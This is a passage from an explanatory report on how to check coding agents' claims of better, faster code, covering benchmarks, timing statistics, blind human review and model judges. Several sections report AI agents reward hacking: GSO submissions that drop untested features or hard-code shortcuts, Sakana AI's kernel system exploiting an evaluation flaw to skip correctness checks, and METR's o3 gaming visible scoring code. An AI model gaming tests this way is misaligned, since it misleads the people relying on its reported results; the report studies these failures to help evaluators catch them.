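The model also matters. On the same tasks and tests, GPT-5 did about as well on agent code as on human code in three of the four benchmarks, while GLM 4.7 did worse on agent code in all four. Newer models don't reliably write tidier code. In the tests by Orlanski and colleagues, erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.7.

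None of these studies tests the same models on every measure and every kind of task, so they can't show how much each factor contributes. The gym company mainly needs to know whether Monday's code is better than Friday's, and an agent that writes worse code than a good engineer could still improve a neglected codebase.

### Whether good process predicts good results

Another approach is to score how the agent worked. In *RigorBench*, Madiraju and Madiraju (2026) award points for seven habits, including writing a plan, testing the work and recovering from errors without repeating a failed fix. They ran four harnesses with the same model on the same 100 tasks. Their own harness, which forces the agent to plan first, scored 0.53 for process, while the other three scored about 0.40. It also scored highest for results, with 0.83 against 0.64 to 0.72 for the others.

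The authors disclose the conflict of interest and concede that their harness leads on process partly because the benchmark rewards planning. The comparison also depends on one harness differing from three others. Within a single harness, the process score barely predicted which tasks would succeed. The correlation was 0.12 for their own harness and 0.05 for the plainest one, and neither was statistically significant. A correlation of 0.12 accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in results.

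Deng and colleagues similarly found that agents that read more of the codebase tended to score higher than others from the same vendor. But the agents that read the most, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were also newer than the models they beat, so reading more may not have caused the higher scores. The gym engineer can reasonably start her checks with the pull requests that the agent never tested, but a tidy plan is a poor reason to skip any of the others.

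## Checking a claim that the code runs faster

Speed looks like the easiest of the gym company's three claims to check because a program can time both versions, but accurate timings alone don't confirm the claim. Suppose the agent reports on Monday that 95% of searches now return within 300 milliseconds, compared with 600 for Friday's version. That is a runtime speedup of 2, the old running time divided by the new one. The claim could still be wrong, for example if the new search gives different answers or if the agent timed only the easy searches.

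The order of the checks matters because an early failure makes the rest pointless. The engineer first confirms that both versions give the same answers to requests the agent hasn't seen. Next she checks that the comparison is fair to Friday's version and that the workload resembles a real day. She then times both versions repeatedly in a fixed environment and reports an interval instead of the best run. Somebody else repeats the measurement, and finally she checks the effect on the whole service.

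### Answers, baseline and workload

The test requests should include awkward cases, such as a search for a gym that has closed, and they should mix searches with bookings. A search page that stores its earlier answers will be very fast, but those answers will be wrong once somebody takes the last place in a class.

Weak checks at this step have inflated benchmark results. In KernelBench, a model writes GPU kernels, the small programs that do an AI model's arithmetic on graphics processors. The grader runs each kernel on random inputs and compares its output with a reference answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that those inputs didn't vary the shape or memory layout of the data, and that kernels with a threading error had passed. It estimated that the benchmark overstated the rate of correct kernels by 31%. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on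 training a model to write kernels, reported another grader flaw that let a kernel pass after computing only part of the answer.

For a fair comparison, the engineer should run Monday's and Friday's versions on the same machine, with the same data and settings. If she always times Friday's version first, Monday's may benefit from data that the database has already loaded into memory, so she should alternate the order. She should also check how good the baseline was. If somebody had left a debugging option on in Monday's version, the agent might double the speed just by switching it off. That would be useful to the company, but it would be little evidence of how the agent will do on well-kept code.

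The choice of workload can also make a measured speedup misleading. *Kevin* reports that many KernelBench inputs were so small that kernel startup overhead took up much of the measured time. Large inputs can give a very different result from small ones. In *SWE-Opt*, Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026) measured one model-written change whose speedup grew with input size, reaching about 100x.

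Combining several speedups into one number also needs care. Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, give the example of a change that makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower. The geometric mean of 1,000 and 0.1 is 10, which looks like a large improvement. The harmonic mean, which is the number of tests divided by the sum of the reciprocals, is 2 / (0.001 + 10), or about 0.2. If the two tests originally took equally long, 0.2 is also the speedup in their total time, so running both now takes five times as long. The gym engineer's plan avoids this problem because it replays a day of traffic, in which common searches count for more.

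### Timing noise

The same program takes a slightly different time on every run, because other processes compete for the machine and the processor changes speed. Sarıkayak and colleagues run the code until its times settle, since the first few runs are often slow, and then repeat it until the 90% confidence interval around the average is narrow enough. They do this in several fresh containers, which are isolated copies of the software environment, because some conditions, such as how the program is laid out in memory, stay the same within one container and differ in the next. More repeats in a single container wouldn't reveal that variation. They count a change only if its effect is at least twice the noise.

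The engineer can check a claimed twofold speedup with less statistical work than a small one. Suppose she tests another of the agent's changes by running each version ten times. Friday's version averages 600 milliseconds and Monday's 582, each with a standard deviation of 20. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ranges from about 1 millisecond slower to 37 milliseconds faster, so she can't yet tell whether the change helped. An agent that compared its best run with Friday's average would probably have reported about 550 milliseconds, or 8% faster.

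### The best of many tries

Suppose the agent tries 100 changes to the search code, none of which has any effect, and times each of them once. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1%, the luckiest change will look about 2.5% faster, even if the agent reports every timing accurately, because the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the engineer times that change again, she should expect no gain, because it only looked faster by luck.

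Averaging 25 runs of every change would cut the noise to 0.2% and the winner's false gain to 0.5%, but it would take 25 times as much compute. It takes less compute to time all the changes roughly and then time only the winner carefully.

Keeping several winners makes the error larger. About 16 of the 100 useless changes will look at least 1% faster, with an average apparent gain of about 1.5%. Those gains add up to a false improvement of 24%. The engineer should therefore ignore the sum of the gains in the agent's report and time the finished version against Friday's.

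### From one function to the whole service

Some speedups are real and still matter little. If a program runs for 100 seconds and one function accounts for 20 of them, making that function ten times faster saves 18 seconds. The program now takes 82 seconds, a total speedup of 100/82, or about 1.22. In general, if a part takes a fraction *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times faster, the total speedup is

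1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a function takes 20% of a program's runtime, the program would run only 1.25 times as fast even if the function took no time at all. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. Similarly, if a gym customer's phone spends 900 milliseconds connecting and drawing the page, cutting the search from 600 milliseconds to 300 only reduces her wait from 1.5 seconds to 1.2.

The formula assumes that the rest of the program stays the same, but a faster function may use more memory and slow down other parts of the program. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), which adds hidden tests to KernelBench, concludes that such memory trade-offs determine how well a kernel really performs. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) therefore tests each kernel inside the complete framework that will use it. It argues that results for an isolated kernel often track the results that matter in deployment but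 aren't equivalent to them.

### What optimisation benchmarks have found

Several benchmarks test whether agents can repeat performance work that experts once did on public software projects. Besides *SWE-Opt* and *GSO*, the largest is *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), which is built from nine Python projects. The GSO score below comes from AIMS Lab's copy of the official *GSO* results, which covers models up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

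| Benchmark | What the agent gets | How it scores a change | Best agent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO, by Shetty and colleagues | The project and one performance test, while others stay hidden | Success if it is correct and reaches 95% of the expert's speed | 44.1% of 102 tasks (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| SWE-fficiency, by Ma and colleagues | The project and the workload that decides the score | The agent's speedup divided by the expert's, combined by harmonic mean | 0.225 over 498 tasks (Claude 4.5 Opus) |
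| SWE-Opt, by Sarıkayak and colleagues | The project and a description of the task, with no performance test | A change in running time counts only if it exceeds the noise | 17.6% of 102 tasks (Gemini 3.1 Flash), against 93.1% for experts |

GSO scores have risen quickly. In the original paper, no model succeeded on even 5% of the tasks.

The SWE-fficiency score is the harmonic mean, across tasks, of the agent's speedup as a fraction of the expert's, so the worst results weigh heavily. A low score doesn't mean that an agent typically falls far short of the expert. Claude 4.5 Opus had the best score, which was below 0.25, but it beat the expert on 43% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% and scored only 0.148. On at least one task, the expert's version ran 249,000 times faster than the original. An agent that left that code unchanged would get the minimum of 0.001 for the task, and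 its overall score would be 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33, even if it matched the expert on the other 497. A company that can discard bad changes before release may care more about how often an agent beats the expert than about this score.

*SWE-Opt* reports weaker results than SWE-fficiency. Gemini 3.1 Flash, working as an agent, produced correct code on about 96 of the 102 tasks, but changed the running time by more than the noise on only 18. The other two agents did no better, so more than four in five correct changes made no detectable difference. The results probably differ partly because Ma and colleagues gave agents the slow workload, so the agents could time each attempt, whereas Sarıkayak and colleagues kept their performance tests hidden. The three agents tested also don't include the strongest current models.

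*SWE-Perf* (2025), an earlier benchmark, also found a large gap between models and experts. But its timings come from the projects' own unit tests, and Ma and colleagues object that developers keep such tests short and don't design them to reveal slow code.

### How apparent gains fail inspection

*Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) describes how GSO's creators later reviewed the changes that agents had submitted. They gave GPT-5 the tests, the expert's change, the agent's change and a rubric (a written list of grading criteria), asked for several independent verdicts, and took the majority. On average, GPT-5 judged 30% of attempts to be reward hacking. The correctness tests caught many of these, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed them.

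Requiring 95% of the expert's speed removed most of the remaining reward hacks, since crude tricks rarely make code that fast. *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* puts the remaining rate at 1% to 5%, which was still enough to move OpenAI's o3 from second place to sixth. These rates depend on the judgment of a language model, which Shetty and Jain tuned by checking hundreds of cases by hand. They concede that the boundary of reward hacking can be surprisingly unclear. AIMS Lab doesn't state whether its scores leave out such cases.

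Telling the agents not to do this wasn't enough. The GSO prompt, reproduced in Epoch AI's *GSO*, asks for general improvements and warns against optimising for the specific inputs shown. Agents in AM-Bench's short tasks nearly always obeyed a stated restriction, but agents on GSO had to solve a hard problem to raise a number.

Most false speedups fall into a few kinds. An agent may make a program faster by removing a feature that no test covers, or by adding a shortcut that works only for the tested inputs. The program may reuse answers from an earlier timed run, or finish some of its work after timing stops. Sometimes the timed run never uses the new code. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes cases where a model wrote a kernel and then called something else.

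Evaluators can address some of these problems. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) checks correctness several times on fresh random inputs and clears the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, before every timing. It also scores kernels against the hardware's limits, which gives a quick plausibility test because a reported speed beyond those limits can't be real.

Agents seem to game a score more often when they can read how it works. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, found that o3 hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked the reward in every run, according to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR tentatively attributes the difference to agents being able to see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench,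 though those tasks were also harder and used a different harness. The most hackable task was speeding up a script that adjusts a trained model, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*.

The gym engineer should therefore let the agent write its own timing script and keep her own where the agent can't access it. She can also compare the speedup on traffic the agent worked with to the speedup on traffic it didn't have. If the speedup is 2.0 on the first and 1.1 on the second, the agent has probably fitted the code to its examples. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies the same idea to thousands of optimisation runs, with one set of tasks for the agent and a held-out set for the evaluators.

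### Sakana AI's kernels

The best-known false speedup comes from the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in February 2025. The system used language models to write GPU kernels and improve them over many rounds. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported the company's claim that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch, a standard library for building AI models.

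Outsiders ran the kernels and couldn't confirm the speedups. Sakana then acknowledged in a statement that its system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, likened this to marking one's own homework. Sakana also apologised, said it had made its tests more robust, and promised to revise the paper. The statement is preserved on the wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer*.

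Sakana had tested the kernels in-house, but with the same evaluation code that its system had learned to exploit, so repeating the timings wouldn't have helped. The error came out because outsiders could test the kernels. An independent rerun should therefore be done by a different person, using a separately written check.

### Two speedups in training code

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got a much smaller but more believable number from a system he called autoresearch. Fortune (2026) reports that he let an agent experiment for two days with how a small language model was trained. The agent could edit one training script, and each trial lasted at most five minutes. If the model's error was lower at the end, the agent kept the change and built on it. It found 20 improvements in 700 experiments.

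Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model. According to adlrocha in *Auto-research*, the time that model needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is an 11% reduction, or a speedup of 1.12. adlrocha also notes that one change fixed an omission in code that skilled people had been tuning for months.

Some of the 20 trials selected from 700 may have done well by luck, as described above. But Karpathy selected them on the small model and measured the 11% gain on a larger one, where that luck shouldn't carry over, so the figure is more credible than the sum of 20 small gains would have been. However, he measured it himself, and METR (2026) classes autoresearch among anecdotes about AI speeding up AI research.

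Anthropic reports far larger speedups. It repeats the same test with each new model, giving Claude code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

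Since the task stayed the same, the rise from 3 to 52 is decent evidence that the later model is much better at this kind of work. The 52 means less by itself. Anthropic notes in a footnote that it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". The human figure covers less than one working day, and people can go much further with more time. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, METR counted 36 contributors who cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold speedup. Four of their 77 records also credit an AI agent. The contest started from different code, so its 31 and Anthropic's 52 aren't directly comparable.

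The speedrun's winning changes are public, and METR warns that such ideas may be in models' training data, so part of Claude's improvement could come from recalling published tricks. Anthropic also measured the speedup itself and mentions no outside check. None of this suggests that the result is false, but the Sakana case shows why an outside rerun would strengthen it.

In both experiments, the agent had a fixed goal and a number it could check repeatedly. An agent told to "improve this codebase" can work that way on the search page, but it has no comparable way to check after five minutes whether the payment code has become easier to understand. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goals. So the rise from 3 to 52 makes it more likely that the weekend's speed gains are real, but provides very little evidence about the other changes.

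Amdahl's law also limits the effect on research. If optimising training code took 20% of a project's time, making that part 52 times faster would speed up the whole project by a factor of 1.24, hardly more than the 1.22 from a tenfold gain. Anthropic says it has already run into such a limit, because its agents now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Trials with people are needed to find out whether those on the project would finish sooner.

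## Reviewing a sample of the work by hand

The engineer can time the new search page, but most of the agent's 400 pull requests rename, reorganise or delete code, and she would learn very little from timing them. Someone who knows the service has to read them. Reading 60 pull requests, the cap she set but didn't enforce, would have taken 20 hours. Reading all 400 would take 133 hours, so she has to judge most of the work from a sample.

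### Choosing what to read

The reviewer should use a random-number generator to draw the sample from the complete list of changes. Highlights picked by the agent will make its work look better than it is, and people who choose by browsing may favor short changes with clear titles.

Suppose she draws 60 changes and the reviewers find no serious defect, meaning one that would cost customers money, expose their data or take the service down. If a share *p* of all the changes have such a defect, the chance that 60 random ones are all clean is about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a clean sample rules out only defect rates above about 5%, or 20 of the 400 changes. An exact calculation, which accounts for the sample being a sizeable part of the whole, gives a limit of 18. For other sample sizes, the limit on the defect rate is roughly 3 divided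 by the number of changes reviewed, if all are clean.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a rare, severe fault. If exactly one of the 400 changes lets strangers read members' addresses, a random sample of 60 will miss it 85% of the time. She would have to read 380 changes to have a 95% chance of catching it.

So she also reads every change that could do great harm, whether or not it fell into the sample. A simple search can list the changes that touch payments, refunds, logins or personal data, or that delete anything. Suppose 45 changes qualify and seven are already in the sample, which leaves 38 more to read. If the random sample contains three serious defects and the 38 extra changes contain seven, she should estimate the total for the weekend from the random sample alone, which gives 3/60, or about 20 changes. Pooling the two sets gives 10/98, or about 41 changes, which is too high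 because the pooled set contains a disproportionate number of dangerous changes. The estimate from the random sample is still imprecise, since three defects in 60 are compatible with a true rate from 1% to 14%.

### Setting up the review

The reviewers should be people who maintain the service. An outsider can see that a new booking check works, but may not know that bookings enter the system in five places. The engineer who launched the agent shouldn't be the only judge.

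Reviewers also shouldn't know who wrote what. Projects judged contributors by reputation long before coding agents existed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites 2014 research on 659,501 pull requests, in which an author's history with the project and ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites a 2021 finding that projects merged 37% of pull requests from bots and 73% of those from humans, though the bots' work may have been worse.

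A comparison within the same projects is more informative. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined changes to the files that configure servers and networks. After adjusting for factors such as size, it found that projects merged agents' pull requests 4.0 percentage points less often than human ones when the agent's involvement was undisclosed, and 10.4 points less often when it was disclosed. Disclosed work may differ in other ways, but some reviewers probably rate work lower when they know an agent wrote it. At the gym company, the head of engineering could instead favor the agent's work after just paying for the agent.

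The engineer conceals the source of each change by removing names, dates and tool signatures and putting every description into the same format. Reviewers may still recognize the agent's style, so she can ask them at the end to guess who wrote each change. If they do much better than chance, she should report that the concealment failed.

Next she mixes in about 20 changes similar in size and kind to the agent's, which her colleagues wrote and merged last year. Their scores under the same review serve as a human baseline. Without one, she can't tell whether a low score reflects bad work or harsh reviewers.

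For each change, the reviewer decides whether to accept it or request revisions and records the main reason. The reviewer also notes how long the review took, how confident they are and how far the change is from acceptable. For an open-ended goal, the reviewer also needs to record whether the change makes the codebase better, because they could approve 60 harmless renamings and still think the work was a waste of time.

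Finally, a second person reviews 20 of the changes without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. Together with the 60 random changes, the 38 risky ones and the 20 human ones, that makes 138 readings. They take 46 hours, about a third of the time needed to read everything once.

### METR's two studies

The best evidence on how such reviews compare with automatic grading comes from METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, which used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to complete each task. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed, with a margin of error of 19 points.

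METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. Four had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to make a test-passing pull request mergeable, a third of the average time for doing the task from scratch, so a rejected change can still save time.

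By the same arithmetic as above, zero out of 15 is consistent with a true rate of up to 18%. The reviewers weren't maintainers, and they knew they were reading an agent's work. They could compare it with the human solution to each task, but they didn't score the human solutions in the same way, so the study had no human baseline. Both projects also have unusually strict standards.

METR (2026) fixed several of these weaknesses in a March study. It took 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in Python projects, and solutions from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests by agents and 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged. METR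 told them that some of the work was human, but not which.

The review was lenient towards the agents in some ways. METR deleted stray debugging files from their work and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR counted any solution that had failed the automatic grader as one the maintainers would reject. That could have been unfair to the agents, but in a small check of 27 issues, METR found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

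The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human pull requests. METR therefore divided every maintainer score by 0.68, so that the human pull requests would score 100%. On this scale, agents scored 24.2 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the agents solved about 58% of the problems according to the tests, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the work that passes the tests.

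The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to solve the problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found such errors in its work more often. With Claude Opus 4, many outright failures became working solutions with poor code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than the Anthropic models.

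Whether the gap is growing is much less certain, because five models are too few to establish a trend. The automatic grader's scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn alone, the difference was in the opposite direction.

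METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a pull request after the first review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults. The maintainers worked on old issues without their usual automatic checks, and the study covers only three projects, one harness and models up to late 2025. It also tested fixes for reported problems that somebody had already judged worth fixing. The gym company's 400 changes haven't had that judgment made about them.

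### What the human baseline can correct

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's pull requests and 68% of the human ones, METR's adjusted rate for the model is 34/68, or 50%. Every human change was once good enough to merge, so METR treats the rejections of human work as noise and infers that the same noise led reviewers to reject some good agent work. The adjustment assumes that reviewers wrongly reject good agent work as often as good human work, and that they never accept bad work.

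Either assumption may be wrong. Suppose reviewers accept 10% of the unacceptable changes. If *q* is the share of agent changes that are acceptable, then 0.34 = 0.68*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*), and *q* is 41%. Or suppose some maintainers recognised old human changes and judged them more leniently, which METR concedes is possible. If those maintainers would accept good but unfamiliar work only 60% of the time, the model's true score would be 34/60, or 57%. The opposite error is also possible. Maintainers may have rejected some old human changes because the project's standards had since changed, and an agent trained on newer code might not have that problem.

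The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 pull requests. A 95% interval around 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 42% and 63%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The gym company's 20 human changes would give an even wider range. They are enough to check whether the reviewers are rejecting nearly everything, but too few for her to divide by their acceptance rate and report the result to the nearest percentage point.

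METR's main finding holds despite these doubts. The average gap would disappear only if the human baseline were about 39%, far below any value consistent with the data. Even a baseline of 54% would leave a gap of roughly 15 points. METR also tried a softer standard, counting a change as a success if maintainers rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met that standard, so the adjustment was smaller, but the agents still scored only about half as high as they did with the automatic grader.

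### Evidence on 2026 models

No comparable blind review seems to exist for models released in 2026, so it is unclear how many of their solutions maintainers would merge. Vals AI reports that Claude Opus 5 solves 98% of the quickest tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 97% of those that take a person up to an hour. At those scores, the tests can hardly distinguish the best models. Joel Becker, who worked on METR's study, argued on X that even a tenfold gap closes quickly at the current pace of progress, according to The Decoder. This is an extrapolation that a new review could test.

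The nearest substitute is a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks and set out what they would require before merging a solution. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

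One task was to write a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output is the same today, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each. A maintainer reading the code would notice this at once.

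Snorkel AI (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a "tasteful" solution to 33 tasks (34.7%) in Snorkel's own benchmark, but all three did so on only 13 of the same tasks. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), 221 of 644 repairs that passed the functional tests broke requirements taken from real code reviews, even though the agents had received those requirements.

These results suggest that newer models still often write working code that a maintainer would send back. They can't show whether the gap METR found has shrunk, because the tasks differ from METR's and many were chosen for their difficulty. Programs and model judges also did much of the grading, so the scores depend on how closely their judgments match a maintainer's.

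Merge records from public projects cover far more agent work than hand review can, but they are a weak substitute for it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that over half of agents' pull requests got no visible review early in its data. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human pull requests. Rejections are also hard to interpret. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicate work, or failing builds and tests. Most rejected pull requests closed without any comment on a line of code.

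### Disagreement and fatigue

Experts often disagree about the same change. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) analysed 49,694 reviews from the open-source communities OpenStack and Qt. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions studied drew both positive and negative scores. When the opposing scores were equally strong, the projects still merged the patch 71% of the time. In one Qt review, one person gave the change the highest score and another blocked it because they thought it should have covered more. They argued about its scope for five days without agreeing, and the patch's author, who had contributed several times before, never submitted another patch.

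Some disagreements between reviewers are careless mistakes. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), developers judged whether 189 patches were correct. The researchers later invited some of those who had disagreed with the majority to look again, and five out of eight changed their minds. The invitation may have hinted that they were wrong. To avoid a similar influence, the gym company's second reviewer shouldn't see the first verdict.

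Agreement rates can also mislead, because two reviewers who accept most changes will often agree by chance. Suppose each accepts 14 of the same 20 changes and they agree on 16, or 80%. If they decided at random with the same acceptance rates, they would still agree on 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement moves from chance towards perfect agreement, which here is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. When the two disagree, the engineer should ask them to discuss the change and report how many disagreements remain.

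Requiring both reviewers to approve changes the score a great deal. If each accepts good work 68% of the time and their errors are independent, both will accept only 46% of it, while at least one will accept 90%. The human changes must therefore be judged by the same rule as the agent's. Second opinions are rare in ordinary use. Raida and Hou found that a single developer handled 78.9% of 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025 (reported in Help Net Security, *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, 2026).

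Reviewers also get tired. *First Come First Served* (2022) ran an experiment with 106 reviewers, planting two defects and varying the order of the files. Reviewers found one defect 34 times when its file came first and 18 times when it came last. The experiment did not establish an effect for the other defect. The engineer can keep sessions short and give each reviewer the changes in a different random order, so that the same changes don't always come last. METR found no sign that its maintainers became harsher or more lenient when they saw the same issue again, but that check wouldn't detect fatigue within a session.

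The calculation for 60 clean changes assumed that reviewers notice every serious defect they read, but only 52 of the 106 reviewers in the same experiment found the first defect. If reviewers notice half of the serious defects, the defect rate after a clean sample could still be as high as about 10%, or some 40 changes instead of 20.

Agent code may be especially tiring to review. Carter (2026), in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, presents a Linux Foundation survey in which 64% of maintainers from large projects said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened their reviews. She describes submissions that look clean at first glance but lack coherence or proper testing. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) reports that the survey had 234 respondents in total, so the 64% figure is based on fewer people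 than that.

### Faults that a diff doesn't show

Reviewers usually read a diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites research in which 75% of the defects reviewers found concerned maintainability. Tests mainly detect functional errors, so review and tests catch different kinds of defects.

Some faults aren't visible in the diff. If the agent deletes the year-end accounts routine, the diff shows the deleted function but not the job on another server that calls it. A new payment helper may look sound to a reviewer who doesn't know that an older one in another folder does the same thing. Reviewers can catch some of these faults if they open the whole project and run the service, but that takes longer than 20 minutes.

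Two changes that are harmless separately can also cause problems when combined. Suppose one pull request makes search faster by storing its results, which it discards when the booking system sends a message that a class is full. Another pull request removes that message because nothing used it on Friday. Once the company merges both, search will show free places in classes that are full. A random sample of 60 contains both changes only about 2% of the time, and even then different people may review them. So somebody should also merge everything into a test copy of the service and try to book, cancel and pay as a customer would.

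Other harm appears only when somebody builds on the code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) tests for this much as Patel and colleagues did, by setting the same later tasks on both the developers' code and the agent's. The gym company's sealed feature requests serve the same purpose and are still needed after a favourable review.

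## Using a model as the grader

A model judge can read all 400 pull requests overnight and grade things that ordinary tests can't, such as whether a report answers the question. But it makes mistakes, and if it tends to accept a certain kind of bad work, collecting more of its verdicts won't correct that. Asking a model to estimate how long a task would have taken a person is a separate use, with its own errors.

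### Scoring against a rubric

In rubric scoring, the evaluator writes a list of criteria and gives the judge the task, the work and one criterion at a time. The judge answers pass or fail and cites its evidence, and a program combines the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes a prompt of this kind in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Under that prompt, the judge may pass a criterion only if the submitted files show that the work meets it, and it can't give partial credit.

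The item "refund handling is robust" leaves the judge to guess what "robust" means. A better item is "The pull request contains a passing test in which a member cancels a discounted class 25 hours before it starts and gets back what she paid." It covers one fact, and the judge knows where to look for the evidence. Two engineers would almost certainly reach the same verdict on it.

The result depends heavily on how the program combines the answers. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, has 44 to 90 criteria per task, with a median of 55. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of meeting each of 55 criteria, independently. It will meet 98% of the criteria on average, but all 55 on only 33% of tasks. On another benchmark, which requires every criterion to be met, Artificial Analysis shows a response about a genetic disorder that met 90.9% of them and still failed. The percentage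 alone doesn't show whether what the response missed was trivial or dangerous.

Work can also satisfy every rubric item and still be bad. A rubric might check separately that search stores its results and that the agent removed unused messages. The two changes that together made search show free places in full classes would pass both items, because neither item covers the combination.

Some benchmarks add checks for harmful errors that an average score would hide. Harvey LAB-AA gives zero to any answer with a material hallucination, such as a clause attributed to a contract that doesn't contain it. FrontierCode treats its essential requirements in much the same way. In Harvey LAB-AA, one judge lists suspect statements, and a second checks each against the source documents and can clear it. According to Artificial Analysis, Harvey's studies found that such hallucinations were a main reason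 experts ranked one otherwise thorough answer below another.

### Choosing between two results

An evaluator who can't list everything that makes a good report may still be able to tell which of two reports is better. In a pairwise comparison, the judge gets the task and two unlabelled results and picks one or declares a tie. The gym engineer could use this method to compare the agent's new payment code with Friday's. She should run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and count a changed verdict as a tie, since some judges favour whichever result comes first.

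*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used human experts to grade models' work in 44 occupations. OpenAI built the benchmark by hiring professionals with an average of 14 years of experience to write tasks based on their own work. On 220 of those tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared models' results with a human professional's, and each comparison took them over an hour.

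GDPval-AA, the version that Artificial Analysis runs, uses the same 220 tasks but compares models with each other. It draws a judge for each comparison from a panel of three models, currently GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and randomises the order. It then fits a rating for each model to all the wins, losses and ties, allowing for how reliable the judgments are. These ratings are relative, so the top model's work could still be unfit to send to a client. The original GDPval avoids part of this problem because it always compares a model's work with a professional's.

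### A judge that inspects the product

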